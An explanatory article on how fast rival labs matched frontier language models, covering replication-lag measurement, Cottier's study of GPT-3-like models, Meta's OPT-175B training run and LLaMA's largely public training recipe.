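# How quickly rival labs replicated frontier language model capabilities

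## What replicating a language model means, and why the delay matters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces the words likely to follow, and after enough training those words form an answer. It produces essays, translations and working computer code the same way. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, led much of the field to believe that larger models trained on more text would keep getting better. Companies in the United States and China have competed since then to build the most capable model. A frontier model is one that is the most capable, or close to it, when it is released.

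Rival labs usually match a new frontier model, sometimes within months. The replication lag is the time between a model's release and the release of a rival's model that performs as well. Measuring it requires deciding what the rival must have done to count as replicating the model and what "as well" means, which is hard without some idea of how developers build these models.

### How developers make a language model

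A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that combines those numbers with the input text. The program's structure is called the architecture. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, starting with collecting and cleaning data. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and after every error the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

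A base model has a great deal of knowledge stored in its weights but is awkward to use. If you ask it a question, it may well continue with more questions. Later training fixes this, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers so that its own answers take the right form. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give responses that a judge scores highly, where the judge is a person or a small model that predicts what people like. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the outcomes, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes two such checks. The developers reward the model's code only if it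 passes every test, and they compare its answers to mathematical problems with the known solutions. A reasoning model is one that has learned, through this kind of reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers.

Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes, as *What Broke & Why* explains. A rival who learns exactly how the leader did its later training therefore still needs a base model good enough to succeed at the task occasionally.

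All these stages draw on four inputs: computing power, data, algorithms and skilled staff. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens this gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula also shows why compute and data are hard to separate, since more text means more operations.

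Algorithms include new procedures, such as the transformer when it first appeared, and knowledge of how to use existing ones, such as how large a model to train on a given budget. Staff are the people who can keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing.

Some inputs are easier for a competitor to obtain than others. A competitor can read about an algorithm in an afternoon if its inventor publishes it. But it has to pay for chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Data falls somewhere in between, because much of the raw text is on the open internet but a developer can keep its filtering methods secret.

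### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examined nine GPT-3-like models. Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of any product of AI research from one group to another, whether a trained model, a dataset, code or an idea, and concentrates on four routes.

The first is open publication, in which the developers, or someone with their permission, make the original public. Replication takes more work, because a second group has to train a model with an identical architecture from random starting weights and match the original's performance to within 2% on the same benchmarks (standard tests of models). If the original answers 70% of a test's questions correctly, the replica must score between about 68% and 72%. Cottier calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". It is based partly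 on Meta's researchers having described their own model as "comparable" to GPT-3 when it scored about 2% lower on average, and partly on a guess about how much such a difference would affect a model's usefulness.

The third route is incremental research, in which the second group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model, without trying to rebuild anyone else's. The last is multiple discovery, in which two groups arrive at the same result independently. This is hard for outsiders to establish, because they would need to know what the second group knew and when it began work. It matters for judging secrecy, since if a rival was about to find the same method anyway, keeping quiet could have delayed that rival only briefly. Cottier sets aside leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part by 2022.

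Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another route that has grown in importance since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, since it needs a stronger model to start from, but that it can speed the spread of capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret. It fits Cottier's scheme awkwardly because the follower trains its own model, but partly on data produced by the leader's model.

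Replication in Cottier's sense is rare. It requires a published architecture, which developers of frontier models now often withhold, and a company that wants to rebuild an existing model, which few do when they could build a slightly better one. Even among the developers who followed GPT-3, most made incremental improvements instead of replicating it. The replication lag therefore has to be defined more loosely, as the time until a rival releases a model that performs as well, however the rival built it.

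### What counts as a match

The simplest way to replicate a model is to copy it. With a closed model, outsiders can't do this, because they can only send requests to the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the copy performs exactly as the original does because the weights are identical. But a group that downloads the weights does not learn how to make the next model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fully open model from the chip maker AMD, notes that most comparable releases leave their training text, its preparation and the complete training recipe undisclosed or only partly documented. So the date a company starts running a competitor's open-weight model is very weak evidence of how far behind the company is at building models.

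Matching a model's scores is a stronger achievement, because the rival must have trained a model, but scores can mislead. Test questions leak into training data, and a model may then do well because it has in effect seen the answers. The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose questions stay private so that developers cannot train on them. Scores can also mislead when the developer picks the tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 24 of the 35 as tests of vision or of agentic work (multi-step tasks with software tools), found none on long documents, and concluded that the list could not show that K3 was better overall. Combined scores reduce this problem.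 The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, adjusting for the difficulty of each.

A model that matches another's test scores may still be less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests than in real work, partly because tests cover a narrow range of tasks. Usefulness also depends on the software around the model. ChatGPT combines several models with web access, filters and a chat window, so a rival with an equally good model may still have a worse product.

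One way to judge a model's usefulness is to ask people who need its answers. *Archi* (2026) compares several models as an AI assistant for the staff who run CMS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, using ratings from a human panel. The best version built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, scored 0.36 points below the one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but level with the one built on GPT-5.3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. This four-month delay is for one job in one organisation, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for, say, legal drafting. The ratings also leave out advantages that might decide a laboratory's choice, since an open-weight model can be cheaper and keeps the data in-house.

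### Two directions in which to measure the gap

Suppose a leading developer releases a model called Alder on 1 January 2025, and it scores 60 on an agreed scale. If a follower releases a model called Birch on 1 July 2025 and it also scores 60, the replication lag for Alder is six months.

Meanwhile, the leader released an improved Alder on 1 June 2025 that scores 75. An observer on 1 July can now measure the distance between the developers in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, which is six months here. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If an improved Birch reaches 75 on 1 April 2026, the forward-looking gap on 1 July 2025 was nine months, though nobody could have known it then. scaling01 draws the same distinction and notes that people usually mean the backward-looking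 gap, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about money, chips and talent. In practice, scaling01 counts the forward-looking gap from the release of the leader's model, which would make it ten months in this example.

The two figures differ because they depend on different speeds. If both developers improve steadily, and the follower is S points behind, then

backward-looking gap = S ÷ (leader's points per year)

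forward-looking gap = S ÷ (follower's points per year).

On 1 July Birch is 15 points behind. If the leader gains 30 points a year and Birch gains 20, the backward gap is six months, the time since the leader had Birch's current score. The forward gap is nine months, the time Birch needs to reach the leader's current score. The two gaps are equal only when both developers improve at the same rate, and the backward gap is always shorter when the follower improves more slowly.

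Real scores rarely coincide as Alder's and Birch's do. If Birch had scored 65, it would have fallen between Alder's January and June versions. Counting from the weaker version gives six months, which is too long, and counting from the stronger gives one month, which is too short. Another method is to fit a smooth trend line to each developer's releases and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and depends less on any single release, but admits that the result depends on the type of curve and that a trend line can hide a sudden change in pace.

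Release dates also introduce error, because companies often have a model for some time before outsiders can use it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch on 7 April. The lag between two companies' releases matches the lag between their research efforts only if both hold their models back for about the same length of time.

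### Why the delay matters, and a disagreement from 2008

According to Cottier, the spread of models can affect how soon the leading developer reaches far more powerful AI (because it can also use what others share), who the leader is, how large the lead is, and how many developers are in serious contention. For scaling01, the main concern is national power, because a country whose AI can do months of skilled programming by itself would have a large strategic advantage over one whose AI cannot. A government that sees a dangerous capability in one company's closed model has roughly the length of the lag to prepare before other developers offer it too, possibly by releasing weights that nobody can recall.

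The lag is also evidence of what a developer's lead rests on. One developer has higher compute efficiency than another if it gets better performance from the same amount of training compute. Much of this efficiency comes from the public recipe, which is the published architecture, data practice and training methods that most developers share. The rest comes from secret sauce, meaning undisclosed methods or data that make one developer more efficient than others. A lead that rests on compute should last about as long as it takes a rival to raise the money, install the chips and train. If the lead rests on secret sauce, the rival has to rediscover the method, hire someone who knows it or infer it from the model's behaviour, and how long that takes depends on more than money.

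An early version of this question came up in 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The answer depended partly on whether an improvement to one AI would spread to others.

Yudkowsky argued on 3 December that improvements to an AI, and the further gains built on them, were "likely to stay local". AI researchers at the time used many different architectures, and none of them could buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it into a new program. Even if two AIs had identical code, each would store its own learned concept of an apple in a form the other could not read. Different architectures would make sharing knowledge much harder. They would also make it hard to share changes to the code, since modifying your own program is far easier than selling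 the modification to someone whose program works differently. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm, but observed that only a few algorithms ever came into general use.

Hanson replied three days later that the variety was a sign that the technology was young. He argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles, then converge as people learn what works and as the advantages of a common standard lock it in. Competitors then make small variations on an accepted design, and those who keep to an unusual one become marginal. In his view, loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups whose shared standards let them build on one another's improvements. In a further post on 7 December, Hanson added that common standards encourage leaks of information and shared sources, which would limit how far the first developers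 to succeed could pull ahead.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson forecast a replication time, and Yudkowsky's claim was about programs that rewrite themselves, not companies that study each other's products. But each view has implications for the lag. If Yudkowsky was right about incompatibility, news of a rival's improvement helps little, because every developer has to work out its own version. Lags should be long and should grow as the leader builds on gains that nobody else has. Rivals should catch up quickly only when the improvement is an occasional general algorithm. On Hanson's view, lags should be short and should shrink as designs settle, because a change that helps one model will help the others with little adjustment. The developers that fall behind should be those with unusual designs.

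Short lags could also occur with very little sharing, if several developers with similar amounts of compute reached the same result independently, or if the follower trained on the leader's outputs. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the follower spent and how it built its model, as well as when it caught up.

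## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 was a transformer with 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, based on an estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's May 2020 paper gave the architecture, the amount and sources of the training text, and the model's scores on many benchmarks. About 60% of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web text, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training text or the software that spread training across many chips. Outsiders could only send requests to the model through a paid service, and OpenAI limited how much they could use it and for what purposes.

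Other developers therefore knew what to build and what scores to aim for, but had to find the chips, write the software and clean the text themselves. Ben Cottier, who studied their progress for Rethink Priorities, counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters at every step and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. By 1 September 2022, Cottier had found 13 such models, including GPT-3 itself.

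### The models that followed

The table lists the main followers, including two that do not meet Cottier's definition. The training dates and the verdicts in the last column are mostly Cottier's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | End of training | Announcement | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peking University and partners | 207 | about Oct 2020 | Apr 2021 | worse |
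| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 | about May 2021 | May 2021 | possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 | about Jun 2021 | Aug 2021 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 | about Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | better |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | about Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | Jan 2022 | Feb 2022 | worse |
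| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | similar (disputed) |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | Jul 2022 | Jul 2022 | similar (disputed) |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 | mid-2022 | Aug 2022 | probably better |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to which of these models were serious rivals. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, using a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's compute range from about a sixth of GPT-3's, in one database, to about ten times that figure, in two rough calculations. Cottier is only 50% confident that it was as capable as GPT-3. Because PanGu-alpha was a Chinese model and HyperCLOVA a Korean one, nobody could compare either with GPT-3 on the same questions. The same was true of two more Chinese models from late 2021, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, though Cottier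 judges them likely to be about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English.

Cottier considers DeepMind's Gopher the first model to beat GPT-3. DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020, and reported a year later that it beat the best previous results on 100 tasks, 81% of those compared. DeepMind finished training seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, but OpenAI had also held its model back before publishing. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put the ends of the two training runs 14 months apart. The papers were 19 months apart. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published about four months sooner and DeepMind about nine, and that both waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

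The lag between GPT-3's release and that of the first rival model to match it was about 15 months if that model was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, or 12 if it was HyperCLOVA. DeepMind already had a better model in the spring of 2021, but the public could not have known this at the time.

### What DeepMind and Google lacked

DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. According to Cottier, they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably performance improved with scale. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources, but that it was unclear whether such a model would have been a priority. Google took about 18 months from OpenAI's paper to train PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3.

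DeepMind was quicker, probably because it had already started. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that the team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This makes it hard to tell how much the published paper helped DeepMind. Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from the effects of inside knowledge and publicity, which grew only after people began posting the model's outputs on Twitter.

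Rethink Priorities estimates that, without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months) before another group either developed a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it, which are formulas for how performance improves with size, data and compute. This estimate is a judgement, and the interval covers both a near tie and a long lead.

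Cottier also estimated how early GPT-3 was, by combining three guesses at when the field would have expected it. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the paper. Allowing for the fact that the largest models often sat ten times above that trend gave July 2020, only two months after. A researcher at another lab thought that GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average is

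0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

The two trend-based guesses are almost two years apart, so this figure depends mostly on how the guesses are weighted. It still supports Cottier's reading that OpenAI reached GPT-3's capabilities first mainly because it was willing to spend more on compute than anyone expected.

### What a replica cost

Cottier knew of only two projects that clearly set out to replicate GPT-3, one by EleutherAI, an independent collective of researchers, and one by Meta. EleutherAI did not succeed. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper, and Cottier at first counted it as a success. The estimates below compare OPT-175B with GPT-3, with 90% intervals in brackets.

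| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Total compute cost, with experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run became about seven times cheaper, mostly because of better chips. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the A100, which reaches 312 trillion, has more than twice the memory, and cost about the same to rent in 2022. Meta also seems to have used its chips more efficiently, reaching 47% of peak speed against a reported 21% for GPT-3, though Cottier warns that developers may not all measure this the same way. If the two percentages are accurate and comparable, each of Meta's chips did 5.6 times as much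 useful work per second as one of OpenAI's, which accounts for most of the saving.

The total compute costs are much less certain than the costs of the final runs. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on preliminary work, so Cottier assumed, based on intuition and one expert's opinion, that a project's total compute cost was two to five times that of its final run.

Compute was the main obstacle for everyone outside the richest labs. Cottier estimates that in an average project of this kind, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval: 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text (7 to 97). The second obstacle was a shortage of skilled staff, which salaries understate because few people had ever trained a model of this size and a new group could not easily hire them. Cottier thinks a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models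 of a billion parameters or more, and that about 40% of its members had to work on infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware that keep a large training run going.

Money can make up for inexperience to some extent. Cottier's model of the trade-off is

budget = K × Q × P × r ÷ U,

where Q is the number of operations in the final run, P the list price of renting a chip per operation at peak speed, r the fraction of that price the developer really pays, U the fraction of peak speed it achieves, and K the ratio of all the compute it uses to that of the final run. For a model of GPT-3's size on rented A100s, Q × P is about $0.82 million. A top lab that owns its chips (r = 0.3), runs them at half their peak speed (U = 0.5) and spends only as much on experiments as on the final run (K = 2) needs about $1 million. A less experienced group might pay 63% of the list price, reach 30% of peak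 speed and use five times the compute of the final run, and it needs about $8.6 million.

Allowing for error, Cottier concludes that only the top three to seven labs could have built a replica for about $2 million, while four people with the minimum experience could have built one for $10 million. The model is crude, for example in treating chip ownership as a sign of talent, and Cottier gives its conclusions a 70% chance of being roughly right. But it fits what is known about who built these models. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a collaboration with one. Even BLOOM, built by an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, depended on the start-up Hugging Face and on about €3 million of computing time from French state agencies.

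Free software helped these developers split a very large model among many chips, a step OpenAI had not explained publicly. In April 2021, researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere described how to do this with thousands of chips and released the code in a toolkit called Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used. Cottier ranks such tools third among the factors that sped up the followers, after the publicity around GPT-3 and donated computing time.

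### The OPT-175B training run

Meta is unusual in having published what went wrong during training. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it would release its development notes and the full logbook of the training run. Researchers could apply for the weights of the largest model, and anyone could download the smaller ones.

In *OPT* (2022), Zhang and colleagues at Meta report training the model on 992 A100 chips, each doing 147 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, the chips could have done the 3.15 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in about 25 days, but the run took about two months. Hardware kept failing, and one broken machine can stop the whole job. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and the system restarted it automatically an estimated 70 times or more, for a total of nearly two restarts a day.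 Engineers took more than 100 servers out of service. According to Glenn Lockwood's reference page *OPT-175B*, the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time.

Training was also numerically unstable. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, should fall slowly during training, but in a very large model it sometimes jumps and may never come back down. Meta stored most of its numbers in a 16-bit format with a narrow range, in which very small values round to zero. To prevent this, engineers usually multiply the loss by a large factor during the calculation and lower the factor whenever the numbers grow too big. In Meta's run, the factor sometimes fell towards zero at about the time the loss went out of control. The engineers then restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with different settings. They lowered the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights),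 put tighter limits on the size of each step, and at one point switched to a different training algorithm and back.

None of this was in OpenAI's paper, and a team could not learn all of it cheaply in advance. The abstract of a talk on the project at @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists hardware failures, numerical instability and the limits of carrying over results from small experiments among the talk's topics. If small runs do not predict how a large one will behave, teams have to get some of the experience from large runs, which only well-funded groups can afford.

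### Whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3

On the 14 benchmarks where Cottier could compare the two models, OPT-175B scored about two percentage points lower than GPT-3 on average (90% interval: 1 to 5). That just met the study's 2% threshold for a replication, but Cottier had set the threshold partly with this model in mind, so meeting it is weak evidence of replication. Some of the comparisons were also uncertain because Meta's researchers took most of GPT-3's scores from the 2020 paper, and on one reading test they could not reproduce the published result when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's service.

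BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, later tested BLOOM and OPT-175B on the same set of tasks, and both averaged about 47%. This was an outside check on OPT-175B, but it did not include GPT-3, so it shows only that the two public models performed about equally well.

Readers of Cottier's study commented that practitioners often found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3, and that some thought it worse even than the far smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. One reader noted that OpenAI had kept improving the model behind its service, so people in 2022 were comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the GPT-3 of 2020. Cottier replied that this did not justify counting OPT-175B as a successful replication, since Meta had compared it mainly with GPT-3's 2020 scores. Cottier also conceded that the study would probably not count it as one if started afresh. A January 2023 correction describes both OPT-175B and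 BLOOM as "very likely to have significantly worse capability overall" than GPT-3.

Jingfeng Yang reached a similar verdict in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (February 2023). Yang considers a reproduction a failure if a model of similar or greater size does not match the results in the original GPT-3 paper. By that standard, Google's PaLM succeeded, while OPT-175B and BLOOM both failed to some extent. Yang relies partly on users' experience and on HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, but this evidence compares the public models with OpenAI's improved models rather than the original GPT-3. A fairer comparison uses versions of the public models that were also trained further to follow instructions, and Yang reports that these were still much worse than OpenAI's and Google's equivalents.

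Yang's explanations begin with the data. OpenAI and Google trained a classifier to filter out low-quality web pages, and Meta and BigScience did not. Meta's text still contained many duplicates, and BigScience's drew heavily on academic sources. OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 500 billion, sampling the better sources more often. Meta also trained on 300 billion tokens but had only 180 billion available, so it used the average passage about 1.7 times.

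Yang also blames how Meta and BigScience handled instability. Google used a number format with a wider range, and when the loss jumped, it went back about 100 steps, skipped the next few hundred batches of text and continued with the same settings. Meta's repeated changes to its settings mid-run probably did harm. BigScience used the better format but kept an extra layer it had added to fix problems with the old one, and that layer is known to make a model worse at tasks for which it has seen no examples.

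These are informed guesses. Nobody has retrained OPT-175B with better data to see how much of the gap would close, and in early 2023 a single attempt would have taken about a thousand A100s for two months. Yang also mentions recent evidence that duplicates matter less than researchers had thought.

If Yang and Cottier's later work are right, the figure of 23 months to a successful replication is too short, because no explicit attempt had succeeded by the end of 2022. The failure also weakens Cottier's earlier conclusion that neither data nor algorithmic insight held the followers back much, since text was cheap and most insights were public. Meta had the published architecture, enough chips and a capable team, yet it produced a weaker model. It seems to have lacked some knowledge of how to handle the data or conduct the training run, which OpenAI had not published. This know-how was scarce,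 but OpenAI was not alone in having it, as DeepMind and Google both built better models than GPT-3 without access to OpenAI's data or code.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI was founded to replicate GPT-3. The group had almost no money and began on chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were too few to train a model of that size. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, then offered its hardware for free because it wanted someone to test the machines and show it what training a large model required. The group used this hardware to train GPT-NeoX-20B, finishing in January 2022, and released the weights in February.

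Sid Black, who did the largest share of the work, told Cottier that compute was the limit and that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips from CoreWeave. After reading Cottier's doubts in a draft, Black put the chance at 40 to 50%. The team was competent. It ran its chips at 38% of peak speed and had already trained several models of one to six billion parameters. Stella Biderman, another leading member, said that they had also talked to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to learn as much as they could, and had "probably got a bit lucky" given how little testing they had done.

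Two months after that run ended, a DeepMind paper showed that 175 billion parameters had been the wrong target. Hoffmann and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the training text grows. For GPT-3, with N at 175 billion and D at 300 billion, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, for a total loss of roughly 2.00. Most of the avoidable error thus came from too little text. Cottier found that the cheapest way to reach the same loss is to train a model of about 15 billion parameters on 1.17 trillion tokens. This takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, and costs about $0.3 million on a developer's own chips or $1 million on rented ones. Models with the same loss can still differ on particular tasks, but AlexaTM,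 a 20-billion-parameter model from Amazon with roughly these proportions, beat GPT-3 on two well-known benchmarks.

Cottier's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-NeoX-20B range from 5.0 × 10²² to 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the upper estimate is right, EleutherAI had already used nearly enough compute to train a model as good as GPT-3. It would also have needed more than a trillion tokens of clean text, an amount that Meta assembled from public sources for LLaMA, released in February 2023.

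## LLaMA and the public recipe

In February 2023, nine months after OPT-175B, Meta published LLaMA, a family of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and that Meta trained the models only on publicly available text. The paper also describes the architecture, data sources and training settings. Almost every part came from earlier public papers, so LLaMA is a good test of what the public recipe could achieve by itself.

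### Scores and training compute

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models saw no worked examples before answering, except on MMLU, where they saw five.

| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B | PaLM (540B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
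| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| ARC easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| ARC challenge (harder school science) | 51.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 53.4 |
| RACE middle (reading) | 58.4 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| RACE high (harder reading) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 49.1 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 14.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 21.2 |
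| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 43.9 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 69.3 |

LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on nine of the eleven tests, mostly by a few points. Its large lead on BoolQ is misleading, because most of the gap comes from the format of the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports about 76% on BoolQ when GPT-3 sees worked examples first. The paper also reports 64.3% on TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, where LLaMA-13B scored 56.6%. Meta left GPT-3 out of that comparison, and the two companies used different sets of TriviaQA questions. Overall, LLaMA-13B is about as good as GPT-3, and usually a little better.

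The 65-billion-parameter model performed roughly as well as PaLM except on MMLU, where it did worse. Touvron and colleagues suspect this was because Meta trained it on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while some rivals trained on up to two terabytes of books.

The formula C = 6ND gives the training compute. The factor of 6 comes from counting operations, as Brown and colleagues explain. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the same approximation. For the two models this gives

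GPT-3: 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

LLaMA-13B: 6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.0 × 10¹²) = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP.

Meta thus matched GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. LLaMA-33B took 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, slightly less than GPT-3, yet it scored 57.8 on MMLU and beat GPT-3 on all seven common-sense tests at the top of the table.

Training LLaMA-13B took 135,168 chip-hours, which is less than three days on the 2,048 A100 chips Meta had for the project. The whole project took about five months and, by Meta's estimate, used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, 3.4 times as much as the four final runs together. This is consistent with Cottier's guess that a project needs two to five times the compute of its final run.

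### Where each part came from

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of similar layers (LLaMA-13B has 40), each with two sub-layers. In the attention sub-layer, the model compares each token with the ones before it and takes in information from the relevant ones. In the feed-forward sub-layer, it processes each token separately. The Google team built the transformer for translation, where it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems and took much less time to train.

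Meta changed three details of this design. The first is where normalisation happens. As numbers pass through dozens of layers, they can grow or shrink until training fails, so the model rescales them along the way. The original transformer did this after each sub-layer, but LLaMA does it before each one, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 did. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains that the original order calls for very large changes to the weights near the output at the start of training, so developers have to begin with tiny steps. Normalising first keeps these changes moderate.

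For the rescaling itself, Meta used RMSNorm, which turns each number xᵢ in a list of n numbers into

gᵢ × xᵢ ÷ √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) ÷ n),

where gᵢ is a parameter that the model learns. The usual method also subtracted the average first. Two university researchers, Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction did nothing useful. When they left it out, quality stayed about the same and running time fell by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

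The next change was to the feed-forward sub-layer. The original version multiplies its input x by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. LLaMA uses a variant called SwiGLU:

output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, with Swish(z) = z ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here W, V and W₂ are matrices of weights, and ⊗ multiplies two lists number by number, so a value near zero in the first list blocks the matching value in the second. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design at Google with parameters and compute held equal, and the prediction error fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. Developers had widely copied the design by then, so a rival can adopt such an improvement without understanding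 why it works.

The last of Meta's changes encodes each token's position in the text. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embeddings in *RoFormer*. These rotate a token's internal representation by an angle that grows with its position. If each position adds 10 degrees, the tokens at positions 3 and 7 are 40 degrees apart, and so are those at 103 and 107. Attention therefore depends on the distance between tokens rather than on where the passage begins. Meta took the method from models by EleutherAI.

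The data mix followed earlier practice too:

| Source | Share of training text |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, English pages | 67% |
| C4 (another cleaned version of Common Crawl) | 15% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% |
| Books | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% |

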